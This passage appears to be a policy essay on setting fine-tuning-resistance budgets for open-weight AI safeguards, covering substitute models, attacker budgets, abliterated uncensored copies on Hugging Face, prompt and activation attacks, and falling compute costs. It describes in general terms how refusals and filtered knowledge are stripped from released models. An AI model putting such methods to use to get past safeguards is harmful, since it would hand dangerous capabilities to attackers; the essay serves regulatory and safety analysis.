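Suppose the first open-weight model in a tier withstands a $1 million attack, and the rule requires each later model to withstand an attack that costs as much as adapting the cheapest available substitute. The requirement stays at $1 million as long as every developer meets it. If one company then publishes a model that anybody can unlock for $5,000, the next model has to withstand only a $5,000 attack. Because nobody can recall the weak model's copies, there is no obvious way to raise the requirement again.

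Even a careful company may release a model whose safeguard passes a properly run test and is later broken by a cheaper attack. The company may also be in a country where the rule does not apply. A developer could deliberately publish a small, weakly protected model and then cite it as the substitute that justifies weak safeguards on its larger one. A rule could ignore a developer's own earlier releases, but companies could get around that by citing each other's.

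Requirements can also fall gradually, even if no release is much weaker than the one before. Tests are noisy, so a regulator would probably accept a safeguard that came close to the reference. If the regulator allowed a 10% shortfall each time, every developer used all of it, and each release became the next reference, the requirement would drop from $1 million to about $350,000 after ten releases.

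A similar problem affects rules that compare a model's capability with whatever is already available. DeepSeek published such a policy in December 2026, and IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* describes its levels:

| Level | Capability of the new model | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Allowed |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the global frontier | Analysis against "red lines" (unacceptable outcomes), strict mitigation, explicit approval and a test without safeguards |
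| L3 | At or above the global frontier | Not allowed unless the company documents an adequate safety margin from the red lines |

A DeepSeek model can drop from L2 to L1 without becoming any safer if a rival publishes a stronger model. DeepSeek still won't release a model if it judges the remaining risk unacceptable, according to 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*. That judgement doesn't depend on rivals, although the company makes it itself.

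Wallace and colleagues cautioned that, under their own method, a series of open releases could raise capability to High or Critical without any single release looking like a large step. They advised developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk. Tse and colleagues likewise want developers to review cumulative trends periodically.

Fixed tier thresholds are less exposed to that kind of drift, because the developer of the first open model to cross one can't cite another that already has. But the cost of a substitute may still fall suddenly. OpenAI's cyber experiment suggests that even a lot of fine-tuning does little for a model that is well short of a tier, so before the first crossing the cheapest substitute may cost millions, if one exists. Once somebody publishes a weakly protected model above the threshold, a substitute may cost a few thousand dollars. A requirement that can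 fall that far in a day is hard for a developer to plan around, especially since they have to build the protection into the model months before release.

### Ways to stop the slide

One reply is to freeze the baseline by counting only models available before a certain date as substitutes, so that later releases can't lower the requirement. OpenAI similarly defines its High threshold for biology by how much a model helps compared with the tools available in 2021.

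The budget then depends largely on the date chosen. If GLM-5.3 does reach High in cyber, a baseline from early 2026 might produce a demanding budget for that tier, while one from September would produce a budget near zero. Even if the list of models is frozen, new attacks can lower the cost of adapting them. A regulator could freeze the dollar figure as well, but that would be a fixed budget based on whatever happened to be available on the chosen day.

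Another option is to count only reference models that somebody has judged safe. The EU's Code of Practice uses a similar comparison for a different purpose. A developer that signs it can skip some testing, including outside evaluation, if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a "safe reference model" whose risks the developer has already assessed and found acceptable.

Applied to budgets, this would stop a careless release from affecting anyone else's requirement, because the weak model would never join the list. But it needs a definition of "safe". If a model has to withstand an attack costing $F_k$ to qualify, even the listed model that is cheapest to circumvent costs at least $F_k$ to break. The requirement can therefore never fall below $F_k$, which makes this a minimum budget that takes more administration. The regulator also has to remove a reference model as soon as somebody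 finds a cheaper way to break it.

It would be simpler to set an explicit minimum budget for each tier. Substitutes could lower the requirement, but not below that minimum. This is probably the best of the replies, because it is easy to state and developers can plan for it years ahead. However, some developers would have to build protection that attackers can avoid by downloading another model. This is a reason to set a modest minimum in tiers where weak substitutes already exist and a high one in tiers that no open-weight model has reached.

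Any reduction above the minimum should depend on evidence that OpenAI's study did not collect. A developer that wants credit for a substitute should have to attack that model as hard as its own and show that the same kind of attacker can reach the same tier with it at the claimed cost. A benchmark score for the unmodified substitute isn't enough, because the model may be too large for most attackers to run or may lack the skill the harm requires.

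### Whether strict rules for one developer achieve anything

The weak model stays online under all of these replies, so an opponent can say that they defend the requirement without making the public safer. If six companies can reach a tier and a regulator controls five of them, an attacker will use the sixth company's model. Strict rules might even make things worse by giving the least protected models a larger share of the market.

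This objection matters especially in the United States because most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that the country must make safer open models a national priority or it will cede the field to China. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes that American companies regularly publish capable open models, after independent risk evaluations, in exchange for protection from antitrust law. It acknowledges that the range of models strong enough to compete and safe enough to publish is narrow. Requiring safeguards to withstand a large fine-tuning budget could eliminate that range, since no existing safeguard is known to survive a serious attack on a model that has the dangerous knowledge.

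The objection is largely right for tiers where a weakly protected model is already available. Requiring one more developer to build cyber safeguards that withstand a $1 million attack would do little while GLM-5.3 is free to download. The main benefit would be practice in building and testing durable safeguards before they are needed at a higher tier.

The assumption that companies outside a regulator's reach will never restrain themselves is less convincing. DeepSeek now has conditions for publishing its strongest models. Z.ai wrote its framework with the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI, and it let vetted security partners examine GLM-5.3 before publishing the weights. This early access gave defenders some time but did not produce a durable safeguard, since the published model refused none of Irregular's offensive tasks.

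The objection is weakest where no open-weight model has reached the tier. Attackers can't use a model that doesn't exist yet, so a developer's safeguard still matters even if the developer expects a rival to publish an equivalent within months. That forecast may be wrong, and even if it is right, defenders can use a delay of four to seven months to fix software or prepare for an outbreak. If regulators accept predicted substitutes as an excuse, each developer can cite the others' expected releases, and the first dangerous model may come out sooner as a result.

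## Choosing which attackers to price out, and seeing who is left

A regulator can use the cost of training a new model or adapting a rival's to work out when further resistance to fine-tuning would be wasted, but still has to decide which attackers the safeguard should stop. That depends on what they can spend, what they would gain, and whether someone else might remove the safeguard for them.

### What different attackers can spend

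RAND (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, sorted the groups that might steal a closed model's weights into five "operational capacity" (OC) categories, each with a rough budget. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, reproduce the definitions:

| Category | People and time | Budget for one operation | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional expertise, several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
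| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Criminal hacking groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies |
| OC4 | 100 people with varied expertise, a year | $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, several years | $1 billion | The top-priority operations of the most capable states |

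At $3 per H100-hour, OC1's $1,000 would pay for the 300-million-token attack on a small model nearly 40 times over. OC2's budget would pay twice over for the work that weakened GLM-5.3's refusals. OC4's $10 million would buy about 3.3 million GPU-hours, more than DeepSeek reported for the final training of DeepSeek-V3.

The dollar figures carry over to open-weight models better than the descriptions do, because RAND drew up the categories for theft. It left published models out of its study, since guarding one copy of a file is pointless when anyone can download another. A thief needs hacking skill, cyberattack infrastructure and a way into the company's network. Someone attacking an open-weight model instead needs machine-learning skill, data and perhaps a biologist. A hacking group in OC3 might have nobody who could restore a model's missing knowledge of virology, while two graduate students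 with $10,000 might manage it. A thief may also get caught partway through, whereas someone with a downloaded model can keep trying for years.

RAND also cautions against pricing state attacks at their full cost. States build up tools and staff that they reuse, so one more operation costs them much less than the full amount. Similarly, a company with idle GPUs could fine-tune a model for little more than the price of the electricity.

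Online communities don't fit any of the categories. A hundred hobbyists giving $100 each could match OC2's budget. They also have no deadline and can build on one another's unfinished work. Lone novices belong at or below OC1, although AI agents now supply some of the skill they lack.

### Who gains at each tier

A natural way to set the budget is to identify who gains uplift at a tier and price them out. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold describes people with basic technical backgrounds. An experienced virologist would gain little from a model that only just crosses it, so the regulator need not stop virologists from using one. If the people who do gain can spend $1,000 each, a budget of a few thousand dollars seems enough. CB-2 describes a well-resourced team, so it calls for a budget in the millions. OpenAI's biology tiers follow the same pattern, with novices gaining at High and experts at Critical.

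Cyber is different because a model at OpenAI's Critical tier can carry out a novel attack for anyone able to state a goal, which helps teenagers and intelligence agencies alike. The regulator has to pick the richest group that a safeguard could realistically stop, which is probably OC3, because groups in OC4 can often get the same capability some other way. A tier defined by help to novices therefore doesn't always involve milder harm than one defined by help to experts, and a regulator has to read the definition before assuming who the attacker is.

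*Guardrails Under Test*, a July 2026 article from the Combating Terrorism Center, describes a Tech Against Terrorism tracker that lists more than 30 cases in which AI helped with a real plot or attack. The cases involve at least 11 tools and are linked to more than 70 deaths. The article distinguishes people who radicalise themselves online from organisations that direct attacks, and presents the first group as the greater worry. The count doesn't establish that any attacker needed the AI's help, but it does suggest that a schedule should take lone users seriously, even though they have the least money.

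Setting each tier's fine-tuning budget according to which attackers gain from the model would give budgets from a few thousand dollars at CB-1 to several million at CB-2. This assumes that each attacker has to fine-tune the model personally, but many don't.

### Attackers who have other models

A budget based on the cost of training a model from scratch won't stop states and large technology companies, which can train their own, although a smaller state may lack the engineers or chips to do so. A budget based on the cost of a substitute won't stop anyone for whom another model is good enough. Other defences have to deal with someone planning a cyberattack with GLM-5.3, for example, and a regulator shouldn't count such people among those the safeguard has stopped.

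### Attacks that need no fine-tuning

Some attackers change only the prompt or the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing a request. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) reports that attacks without fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful answers from below 10% to between 16% and 96% on models with safeguards designed to resist fine-tuning. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) also found substantial increases on three models, two of which had safeguards meant to be harder to remove than ordinary refusal training.

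Rewording a request can also make models more likely to comply. The Combating Terrorism Center reports a pilot test of 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, in which changing the stated purpose of a request raised compliance from 17% to 42%. The testers asked each question once and did not follow up after a refusal, so a persistent user would probably do better.

These experiments are limited because the two papers on safeguards tested models with at most 9 billion parameters, and most of the harmful requests in general safety benchmarks are much easier than designing a weapon. But they still matter for a budget. If a cheap attack extracts dangerous knowledge from a model, the circumvention cost is close to zero, even if the safeguard would survive $1 million of fine-tuning. The rule can account for this only if the tester measures dangerous capability, both before and after fine-tuning, with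 the best prompts and changes to activations that an attacker could use.

A model that lacks the relevant knowledge is better protected, because a clever prompt can't bring out knowledge the model doesn't have. But an attacker can supply that knowledge as documents, as in the experiment with textbooks in the prompt. This takes no GPU time beyond running the model, so a limit on fine-tuning compute doesn't constrain it.

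How much this helps an attacker probably depends on the tier. For a known pathogen, much of the relevant material is published. A novice would struggle to choose the right papers and notice which ones were wrong, but someone more expert could assemble a collection once and distribute it with the model, since a few thousand papers fit on a memory stick. No paper contains a complete answer for a weapon that nobody has designed, so a CB-2 team would need the model to combine ideas from many sources and reason about what might fail.

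A model with little background in biology may be bad at that, but the CB-2 team is better than a novice at finding documents and can fill some of the gaps itself. The regulator should assume that every attacker has documents and a browser for free, because it would be unwise to credit a filtered model for lacking information that a search engine can supply.

### One person can remove the safeguard for everyone

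Even where breaking a safeguard does require expensive fine-tuning, most attackers may never have to pay for it. Let $w_i$ be the most that person $i$ would spend on obtaining the dangerous model. Working alone, the person succeeds only if $w_i$ is at least $C_k(\theta)$. If $P$ is the set of people who would publish an unlocked copy, everybody can have one as soon as

$$\max_{j \in P} w_j \ge C_k(\theta)$$

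A novice's own budget stops mattering once someone else publishes a copy of the model with the safeguard removed. Suppose the safeguard costs $50,000 to break and a million potential attackers have $1,000 each. It stops all of them only until one person with $50,000 breaks it and publishes the result.

People already publish many modified models. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported in May 2026 that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024. In a December 2025 talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper put the number at about 7,000, based on a search of the site for two labels that publishers commonly use.

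Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) found a higher figure in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*. They traced how 17,104 models on Hugging Face descended from one another and from known training datasets, and classified 11,598 as uncensored. They tested a random sample of 84, and all were uncensored. However, their definition includes models that never had safeguards. The most popular on the list, with over 19 million downloads, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, an early model that its developer released without any moderation. Many others are compressed or merged versions of models already on the list, so people must have removed safeguards far fewer than 11,598 times.

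Downloads may be a better guide to the effect of a single publisher. *What Does Abliteration Actually Cost*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports about 216,000 downloads for one unlocked version of a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters. Automated systems account for some of these, and most users presumably want fiction, pornography or fewer lectures rather than weapons. Still, one publisher's work gave a very large number of users an unlocked model for free.

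Taking copies down would be difficult. Lin and colleagues say that Hugging Face acts only when a user reports a model, and that a third of the uncensored models they found had spread to five other platforms. Publishers can also avoid platforms, and so could anyone sharing an unlocked copy. NTIA gives the example of Mistral AI, which released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls.

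Hardly any novice can run the strongest models at home, given sizes such as 2.8 trillion parameters. The Combating Terrorism Center calls this a logistics barrier rather than a safety property, because somebody could run an unlocked model in a permissive country and sell access to anyone with an account. Similar businesses exist for smaller models. Lin and colleagues identified 52 web applications built on uncensored models, mostly for erotic role-play but also for writing malicious code. Shutting down a hosted service is at least easier than stopping a file from spreading, and the operator can see what users ask.

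Unlocked copies can also be worse than the originals. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) compared models before and after their refusals were removed, using 21,600 decisions under uncertainty, and found that the removal changed how the models decide as well as what they refuse. Such a copy might mislead a user who needs reliable technical advice without the user realising it. This is weak protection, though, because the altered GLM-5.3 kept nearly all of its measured ability.

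### How much a publisher would pay

To keep an unlocked model from novices permanently, safeguards would have to withstand a larger fine-tuning budget than anyone willing to publish the unlocked model would spend. That sum is hard to estimate. Thousands of modified models show that people will remove safeguards when it costs almost nothing, but not whether they would if it cost $100,000.

Many people who publish unlocked models have reasons that would still hold if unlocking cost more. The developer of a popular tool for removing refusals told NPR that restricting unlocked models to the powerful would "lock in power structures forever", and is preparing in case platforms take such models down. Someone with that view might spend a lot of their own money or raise it from sympathisers. Security companies and police forces have legitimate uses for models that don't refuse, and one of them might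 share its copy.

Businesses can spend more. Muah.AI, an erotic role-play service in the study by Lin and colleagues, reportedly had over 14,000 active users, many of whom paid $19.99 a month. If half of them paid, the service took in about $1.7 million a year. A company of that size could afford to spend six figures to remove the safeguards from a better model, although it would have a commercial reason not to share the result.

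States have far more money than any of these but little reason to publish. An intelligence agency that unlocked a model capable of designing pathogens would probably keep it secret, since publishing it would also endanger the agency's own country. The unlocked model could still leak. If the regulator tried to price out every actor able to publish, whether or not they would want to, no open-weight model could qualify.

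Who would publish depends heavily on the type of safeguard. Hobbyists and businesses want models that don't refuse, so if only refusals protect a model's dangerous knowledge, someone who just wants an uninhibited chatbot may release that knowledge too. If the developer filtered out the knowledge, a hobbyist has no obvious reason to gather hundreds of millions of tokens on pathogens, check them with a biologist and risk prosecution by publishing the result. The most likely publisher may then be well-meaning, such as a university group that trains a filtered model on virology papers for vaccine research and shares it with colleagues around the world. Research grants can run to hundreds of thousands of dollars, and the group might not test whether it had restored anything dangerous.

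For refusals, a reasonable guess is that a willing publisher would spend at most about $1 million, the OC3 figure. A moderately successful business or a large community could raise that much, and it matches the figure suggested in the researchers' informal exchange described earlier. For filtered knowledge, the limit is probably lower, perhaps in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, but the evidence is even weaker. A regulator could improve both guesses by recording how long each new safeguard lasts after release and how much it was expected to cost to break.

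Redistribution changes the schedule that uplift alone would suggest. At CB-1, the budget has to reflect what a publisher would pay, which may be hundreds of times what a novice can afford. At CB-2, the team that gains uplift is already about as rich as a plausible publisher, so redistribution raises the budget less. Budgets would still rise with the tier, but much less steeply than the attackers' own resources.

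No known safeguard comes close to withstanding $1 million of fine-tuning on a model with dangerous knowledge. So if safeguards had to withstand the publisher's budget, developers at these tiers could in practice release only models that lack the capability and can't cheaply acquire it. That seems right where the harm could kill thousands of people. For less severe harms, a regulator might reasonably accept a lower budget and plan for when an unlocked copy appears.

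### What a modest budget still does

A safeguard that costs $20,000 to break would still stop people who download the official version, ask for something harmful and give up when the model refuses, as some impulsive or curious users do. But these users can easily get help. NPR reports that when a member of a cybercrime forum asked how to get past a model's safeguards, another member recommended a free tool that works from two lines of instructions and can finish in minutes.

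The safeguard also delays the first unlocked copy. According to the Combating Terrorism Center, people have stripped the safeguards from large open-weight models within days of their release. If that took three months, software companies could use the new model to find and fix flaws before most attackers had an unlocked copy. In *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, Sytsma (2026) argues that raising the cost of acquiring a dangerous capability helps only for a limited time, because the cost of reproducing it tends to keep falling, and that governments should use that time to work on defences further along the path to harm. A delay is therefore more useful in fields where defenders can make good use of the time.

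Current defences delay attackers very little. Casper says that the best methods applied after pre-training usually resist a few dozen steps of fine-tuning, or perhaps a couple of hundred. Running 200 steps on a model with 8 billion parameters would take about 13 minutes on one H100, with 16 examples of 2,048 tokens in each batch. Any longer delay would come from the time an attacker needs to find settings that work or to handle a very large model.

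A higher price also reduces the number of people able to make the first copy. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that removing safeguards used to be a job for a senior data scientist and that anybody with a $400 laptop can now do it. The tenfold rise in abliterated models since 2024 fits that account, though there are many more models to modify. If the work cost $20,000 again, far fewer people could do it on a whim. Police could investigate those who did more easily, because there would be fewer of them and they would leave billing records with a cloud company.

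These benefits justify requiring safeguards to withstand at least a modest fine-tuning budget, particularly at lower tiers, but they are all temporary. Once a working copy without the safeguard is circulating, the only benefit left is the delay before it appeared. A regulator who approves a release because its safeguard withstands a $20,000 budget should assume that novices will eventually have the model without it.

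### When the model is a small part of the cost

For many attacks, breaking the safeguard is only one of several expenses. A biological weapon also requires materials, equipment, a place to work and people with laboratory experience. These may cost far more than the computing needed to break the safeguard, and some are hard to get at any price.

Let $V$ be the most an attacker would pay for the whole project and $L$ the cost of everything except the model. If nobody has published an unlocked copy, the safeguard puts the project out of reach only for attackers with

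$$L \le V < L + C_k(\theta)$$

A safeguard stops only groups that can pay for the laboratory work but not for breaking the safeguard as well. Groups with less money could not have gone ahead anyway. If, for illustration, the laboratory work cost $2 million and breaking the safeguard cost $50,000, the safeguard would stop only groups prepared to spend between $2 million and $2.05 million, and there are probably very few of those. Sytsma similarly finds that raising the cost of acquiring a capability affects actors near the margin of acquiring it.

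A budget meant to deter a CB-2 team by price therefore has to be large relative to the cost of the whole project, not just the fine-tuning. Controls on other inputs, such as checks on who orders synthetic DNA, may stop more attackers for the same effort. Sytsma expects that such inputs could remain scarce and governable after models no longer are. The exception is a model that reduces $L$ by replacing scarce expertise, because it lets groups attempt the project that otherwise could not.

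Cyberattacks usually need no laboratory, and an attacker may already own the infrastructure. If everything except the model costs $20,000, the same $50,000 safeguard stops anyone willing to spend between $20,000 and $70,000, which includes many individual criminals and small groups. A safeguard that withstands a given fine-tuning budget may therefore stop more attackers in cyber than in biology, provided that nobody publishes an unlocked copy and no comparable model is already free to use.

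## Writing the schedule and allowing for falling costs

A schedule has one row for each capability tier and one required budget in each row. A regulator can fill it in from three sums: what the attackers of concern can spend ($A_k$), the substitute cost ($R_k$) and the from-scratch cost ($S_k$). The largest budget worth requiring is the smallest of the three:

$$B_k = \min\{\,A_k,\ R_k,\ S_k\,\}$$

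Resistance beyond $A_k$ burdens the developer to stop people the regulator isn't worried about, and resistance beyond $R_k$ or $S_k$ only sends attackers to another model. If $R_k$ or $S_k$ is below $A_k$, no safeguard can stop everyone the regulator is worried about. A safeguard can still stop the poorer attackers, but the regulator has to decide on other grounds whether to allow the release.

### An illustrative schedule

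The figures in this example are invented. Suppose training an equivalent of a new model from scratch costs $50 million, and adapting the cheapest rival model costs $200,000. For simplicity, both costs are the same at every tier. The attackers of concern can spend $10,000 at the lowest tier, $1 million at the middle tier and $100 million at the top.

| Tier | Attackers can spend | Budget with a $200,000 substitute | Budget with no substitute | 1% of a $50 million training cost |
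|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $500,000 |
| Middle | $1 million | $200,000 | $1 million | $500,000 |
| Top | $100 million | $200,000 | $50 million | $500,000 |

With the substitute available, the budget rises only twentyfold and then stays level, while the attackers' money grows ten-thousandfold from the lowest tier to the top. A flat budget of $200,000 would work just as well at the upper two tiers, and its only fault would be that it is twenty times too high at the lowest. The case for a schedule is therefore fairly weak where cheap substitutes exist at every tier.

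The case against a flat $200,000 requirement is much stronger when there is no substitute. The requirement would let in middle-tier attackers with between $200,000 and $1 million, and at the top tier it would be 1/250 of the useful budget. The 1% rule does badly with or without a substitute. At the lowest tier, it requires 50 times too much. At the upper tiers, it requires two and a half times the cost of a substitute if one exists. If none exists, it requires only half the useful budget at the middle tier and a hundredth of it at the top.

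Substitutes probably exist at the lower tiers but not yet at the top, so the budgets would be $10,000, $200,000 and $50 million. No known safeguard comes close to withstanding $50 million of fine-tuning, so in practice the top row would bar the release of any model that an attacker could bring to that tier for less than $50 million.

The $10,000 budget in the lowest row is based on the assumption that each attacker does the fine-tuning personally. If the regulator also wants to stop people who would publish an unlocked copy, and guesses that they would spend up to $1 million, the lowest budget rises to $200,000 and the lower two rows become identical.

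The schedule also needs the explicit minimum for each tier that keeps one careless release from lowering the requirement for everybody. Calling it $M_k$, the rule becomes

$$B_k = \max\{\,M_k,\ \min\{A_k,\ R_k,\ S_k\}\,\}$$

If the middle tier has a minimum of $50,000, a rival model that anyone can unlock for $5,000 would lower the requirement from $200,000 to $50,000, but no further.

### Deciding about the attackers who are left

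In the example, a group with $1 million can adapt the rival model whatever the new developer does. A new model that meets its $200,000 budget saves this group no money, so a regulator who cares only about marginal risk could reasonably allow the release.

That conclusion depends on the substitute being good enough. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) points out that one model may replace another for finding software flaws but not for carrying out an intrusion. A regulator should therefore work out $R_k$ for the specific help the tier describes.

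Commey also models how much a release adds to what different groups can do. If a group finds substitutes at a constant rate $\lambda$ per year, the chance that it still has none after $t$ years is $e^{-\lambda t}$. The model's baseline rate for sophisticated attackers is 0.95, which means an average wait of about 1.05 years. After three years, only about 6% would still lack a substitute, so the release would by then have added little to what they could do. Opportunistic attackers, who wouldn't look for a substitute, get nearly the full benefit of the release. The rates are assumptions, and Commey finds that the best policy depends strongly on the ranges chosen for such inputs. Still, the calculation is a good reason to worry about opportunistic attackers even when safeguards can't stop sophisticated ones.

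If the remaining risk is too high, the developer can still offer the model in another way. Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. Developers may release green models as open weights if the risk stays broadly acceptable even after malicious fine-tuning. Yellow models get a restricted or staged release, such as access for vetted researchers or hosting on the developer's servers. Red models, which cross a "red line", stay unreleased pending another evaluation. A required budget would fit naturally into the boundary between green and yellow, although the framework doesn't give one.

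### Making the budget last

A developer can't recall released weights, so a safeguard has to withstand future attackers as well as today's. If the cost of breaking it falls by a factor of $r$ each year, a safeguard that must still cost $A_k$ to break after $T$ years has to cost $r^T A_k$ to break on the day of release.

The essay that proposed keeping the cost of breaking a safeguard above $10,000 for three years used two values of $r$, the factor by which that cost falls each year. If $r$ is 1.4, the safeguard has to cost about $27,000 to break today, because $1.4^3$ is about 2.7. If $r$ is 4.2, it has to cost about $740,000.

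The multiplier belongs on $A_k$ alone. Attackers' alternatives get cheaper too, and if they do so at the same rate as the attack, a safeguard that costs more to break than the rival's does today will still cost more in three years. The budget on the day of release is then

$$B_k = \max\{\,M_k,\ \min\{r^T A_k,\ R_k,\ S_k\}\,\}$$

In the example, the 1.4-fold rate raises the lowest tier from $10,000 to $27,000. The 4.2-fold rate would raise it to $740,000, but the substitute caps it at $200,000, so every tier below the top has the same requirement. The choice of $r$ can therefore matter more than the choice of attacker.

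### Which costs are falling

The lower rate covers hardware only. It matches Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance*, which found that performance per dollar doubled every 2.07 years for GPUs used in machine learning. The higher rate multiplies the lower rate of 1.4 by 3 to account for improvements in training methods. The threefold figure agrees with Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, or fell 2.8-fold a year (95% confidence interval roughly 1.8 to 5.3).

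However, this research measured pre-training, which someone attacking a released model doesn't need to do. Better pre-training methods reduce the resources needed to build a new model that reaches the tier, so they lower $S_k$. They don't change the number of parameters in an already released model or the number of operations needed to run a token through it.

In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach looked at speedruns, in which programmers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. Changes to the model's architecture appear to have contributed the most to the gains in speed. An attacker can hardly use these changes, because swapping the architecture of a finished model means discarding much of what it has learned. The paper estimates algorithmic progress at about 1.6-fold a year when the amount of data and model size are held fixed. That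 is closer to an attacker's position, though the estimate still includes architectural gains.

Efficiency gains may also depend on the scale of training. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an opinion piece by Anson Ho, describes an experiment comparing the transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design. The transformer needed 6.3 times less compute at $10^{15}$ operations and 26 times less at $3 \times 10^{16}$. If efficiency gains generally grow with the size of the training run, estimates from the largest runs will overstate how much compute a small fine-tuning job can save.

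However, much progress now comes from post-training, the further training that turns a pre-trained model into a useful assistant, and an attacker can apply new post-training methods to old weights. Ho estimates that early reasoning models, which learned to work through a problem before answering, improved on some science and mathematics tests by as much as they would have with about ten times more training compute. Ho also cites Anthropic's guess that post-training improves threefold a year, but notes that Anthropic gave no reasoning for it. A threefold rate multiplied by the hardware trend would give slightly more than 4.2, so the essay's higher figure might be about right, though for a different reason.

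These gains help an attacker who wants to make a model more capable. They matter less for removing refusals, which is already so cheap that no plausible $r$ changes the result.

### The latest rates

Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* gives a somewhat faster hardware trend than the essay used. Since 2023, the performance a dollar spent on AI chips buys has grown by about 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on November 5, uses the same rate.

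Ho's best guess is that software progress, including post-training, cuts the training compute needed for a given capability tenfold each year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, estimates a 60-fold yearly fall by giving subjective weights to the trends at different capability levels. Ho considers all such estimates shaky because there is little public data on training compute and the statistical assumptions can change an estimate nearly tenfold.

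The table shows what each rate would require, before any cap, to keep a safeguard out of a $10,000 attacker's reach for three years.

| What gets cheaper | Yearly fall | Cost to break needed today |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, older trend | 1.4-fold | $27,000 |
| Chips, latest trend | 1.49-fold (1.36 to 1.66) | $33,000 ($25,000 to $46,000) |
| Chips, plus training methods at fixed data and model size | 2.4-fold | $135,000 |
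| Chips, plus pre-training efficiency, as in the essay | 4.2-fold | $740,000 |
| Chips, plus Ho's best guess for all training | 15-fold | $33 million |

The last row's rate is reasonable for how fast from-scratch cost falls, but it seems much too high for how fast the cost of attacking fixed weights falls. A regulator who used it for the second purpose would demand $33 million of resistance to stop people with $10,000. A rate between the second and third rows looks more sensible for $r$, with a separate, faster rate for $S_k$.

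However, attackers usually rent GPUs, and rents have risen lately. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) attributes the rise in H100 rents early in the year to strong demand for AI agents and open models and to a jump in memory prices. Asianet Newsable reports that rents for the B200, from the generation after the H100, also rose, by 120% between January and the autumn.

Writing this rise into a schedule would be unwise, because the long-run trend is a safer basis than the latest rental price. Epoch AI's hardware series was also nearly flat until mid-2024, growing 6% a year, and then roughly doubled each year as a new generation of chips arrived. If the present shortage ends in the same way, prices could fall as much in two years as they otherwise would in three.

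### How quickly the ceilings fall

The essay applies its rates to Evo 2, the DNA model that cost about $10 million to train. It says that if costs fall 4.2-fold a year, training an equivalent would cost less than $10,000 in about six years. At that rate it would actually take about 4.8 years, and the cost would be about $7,700 after five.

The same fall would take about 17 years with hardware gains alone, at the latest rate, and about two and a half years with Ho's best guess for software added. Combining the low ends of the hardware and software ranges gives about seven years, and combining the high ends gives about one and a half. Ho's estimates are for language models, and progress may be slower for DNA models, which fewer people build. Even so, an Evo 2 safeguard that would cost $10 million to break is unlikely to cost that much for long.

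The substitute in the example could come within attackers' budgets even sooner, because its cost starts so much lower. At 4.2-fold a year, that cost falls from $200,000 to $10,000 in about two years. Even attackers in the lowest tier could then afford the substitute, so a safeguard built to keep them out for three years would be of little use in the third. If the cost of attacking fixed weights fell only 1.49-fold a year, the developer would need a safeguard that costs about $23,000 to break at release, rather than the $33,000 needed to last all three years.

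A smooth decline describes substitute cost poorly, though. The weights of today's rival model are also fixed, so the cost of breaking it should fall at the same modest rate as for the new model. If that cost fell only with chip prices, it would take seven and a half years to go from $200,000 to $10,000. The release of another, weakly protected model can bring substitute cost down sooner, and cheaper pre-training makes such a release more likely.

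Nobody can predict when that will happen, so the regulator should use the substitute cost on the day of the decision and let later releases affect only later decisions.

### How many years to require

Three years is only an example, and the term should depend on what defenders will do with the time. Commey's model includes a policy that gives selected defenders a model before everyone else. The early access gives them an exclusive head start only if they deploy their protection before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders finish at a constant rate $\mu$ per year, the chance that they succeed within $T$ years is

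$$\frac{\mu}{\mu+\lambda}\left(1-e^{-(\mu+\lambda)T}\right)$$

The same calculation works for a safeguard if $T$ is the time until attackers can afford to break it. The waits in the table are assumptions, except for the 1.05 years, which is Commey's baseline.

| Average wait for the defence | Average wait for a substitute | Chance of success, one-year safeguard | Chance of success, three-year safeguard |
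|---|---|---|---|
| Six months, as for a software fix | 1.05 years | 64% | 68% |
| Two years, as for better outbreak detection | Five years | 36% | 63% |

Two more years of protection hardly help in the first row, because by then the defenders have finished or the attackers have found another model. In the second row they are very valuable. A schedule could reasonably set $T$ at about a year for cyber and three years or more for biology, where defences take longer to build. Nobody has measured how fast open-weight substitutes appear in biology, so the five-year figure could easily be wrong.

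A long $T$ is useless if nobody is building the defence. The regulator should be able to name the measures that the delay is meant to give time to prepare, and roughly when they will be ready.

### The safety margin

The multiplier $r^T$ allows for expected price falls, but not for the chance that testers missed a cheaper existing attack or that attackers' methods will improve faster than expected. Tse and colleagues argue that developers must set the margin of safety differently for open weights, because developers lose most of their other controls at release, but the paper leaves the size of the margin to judgement.

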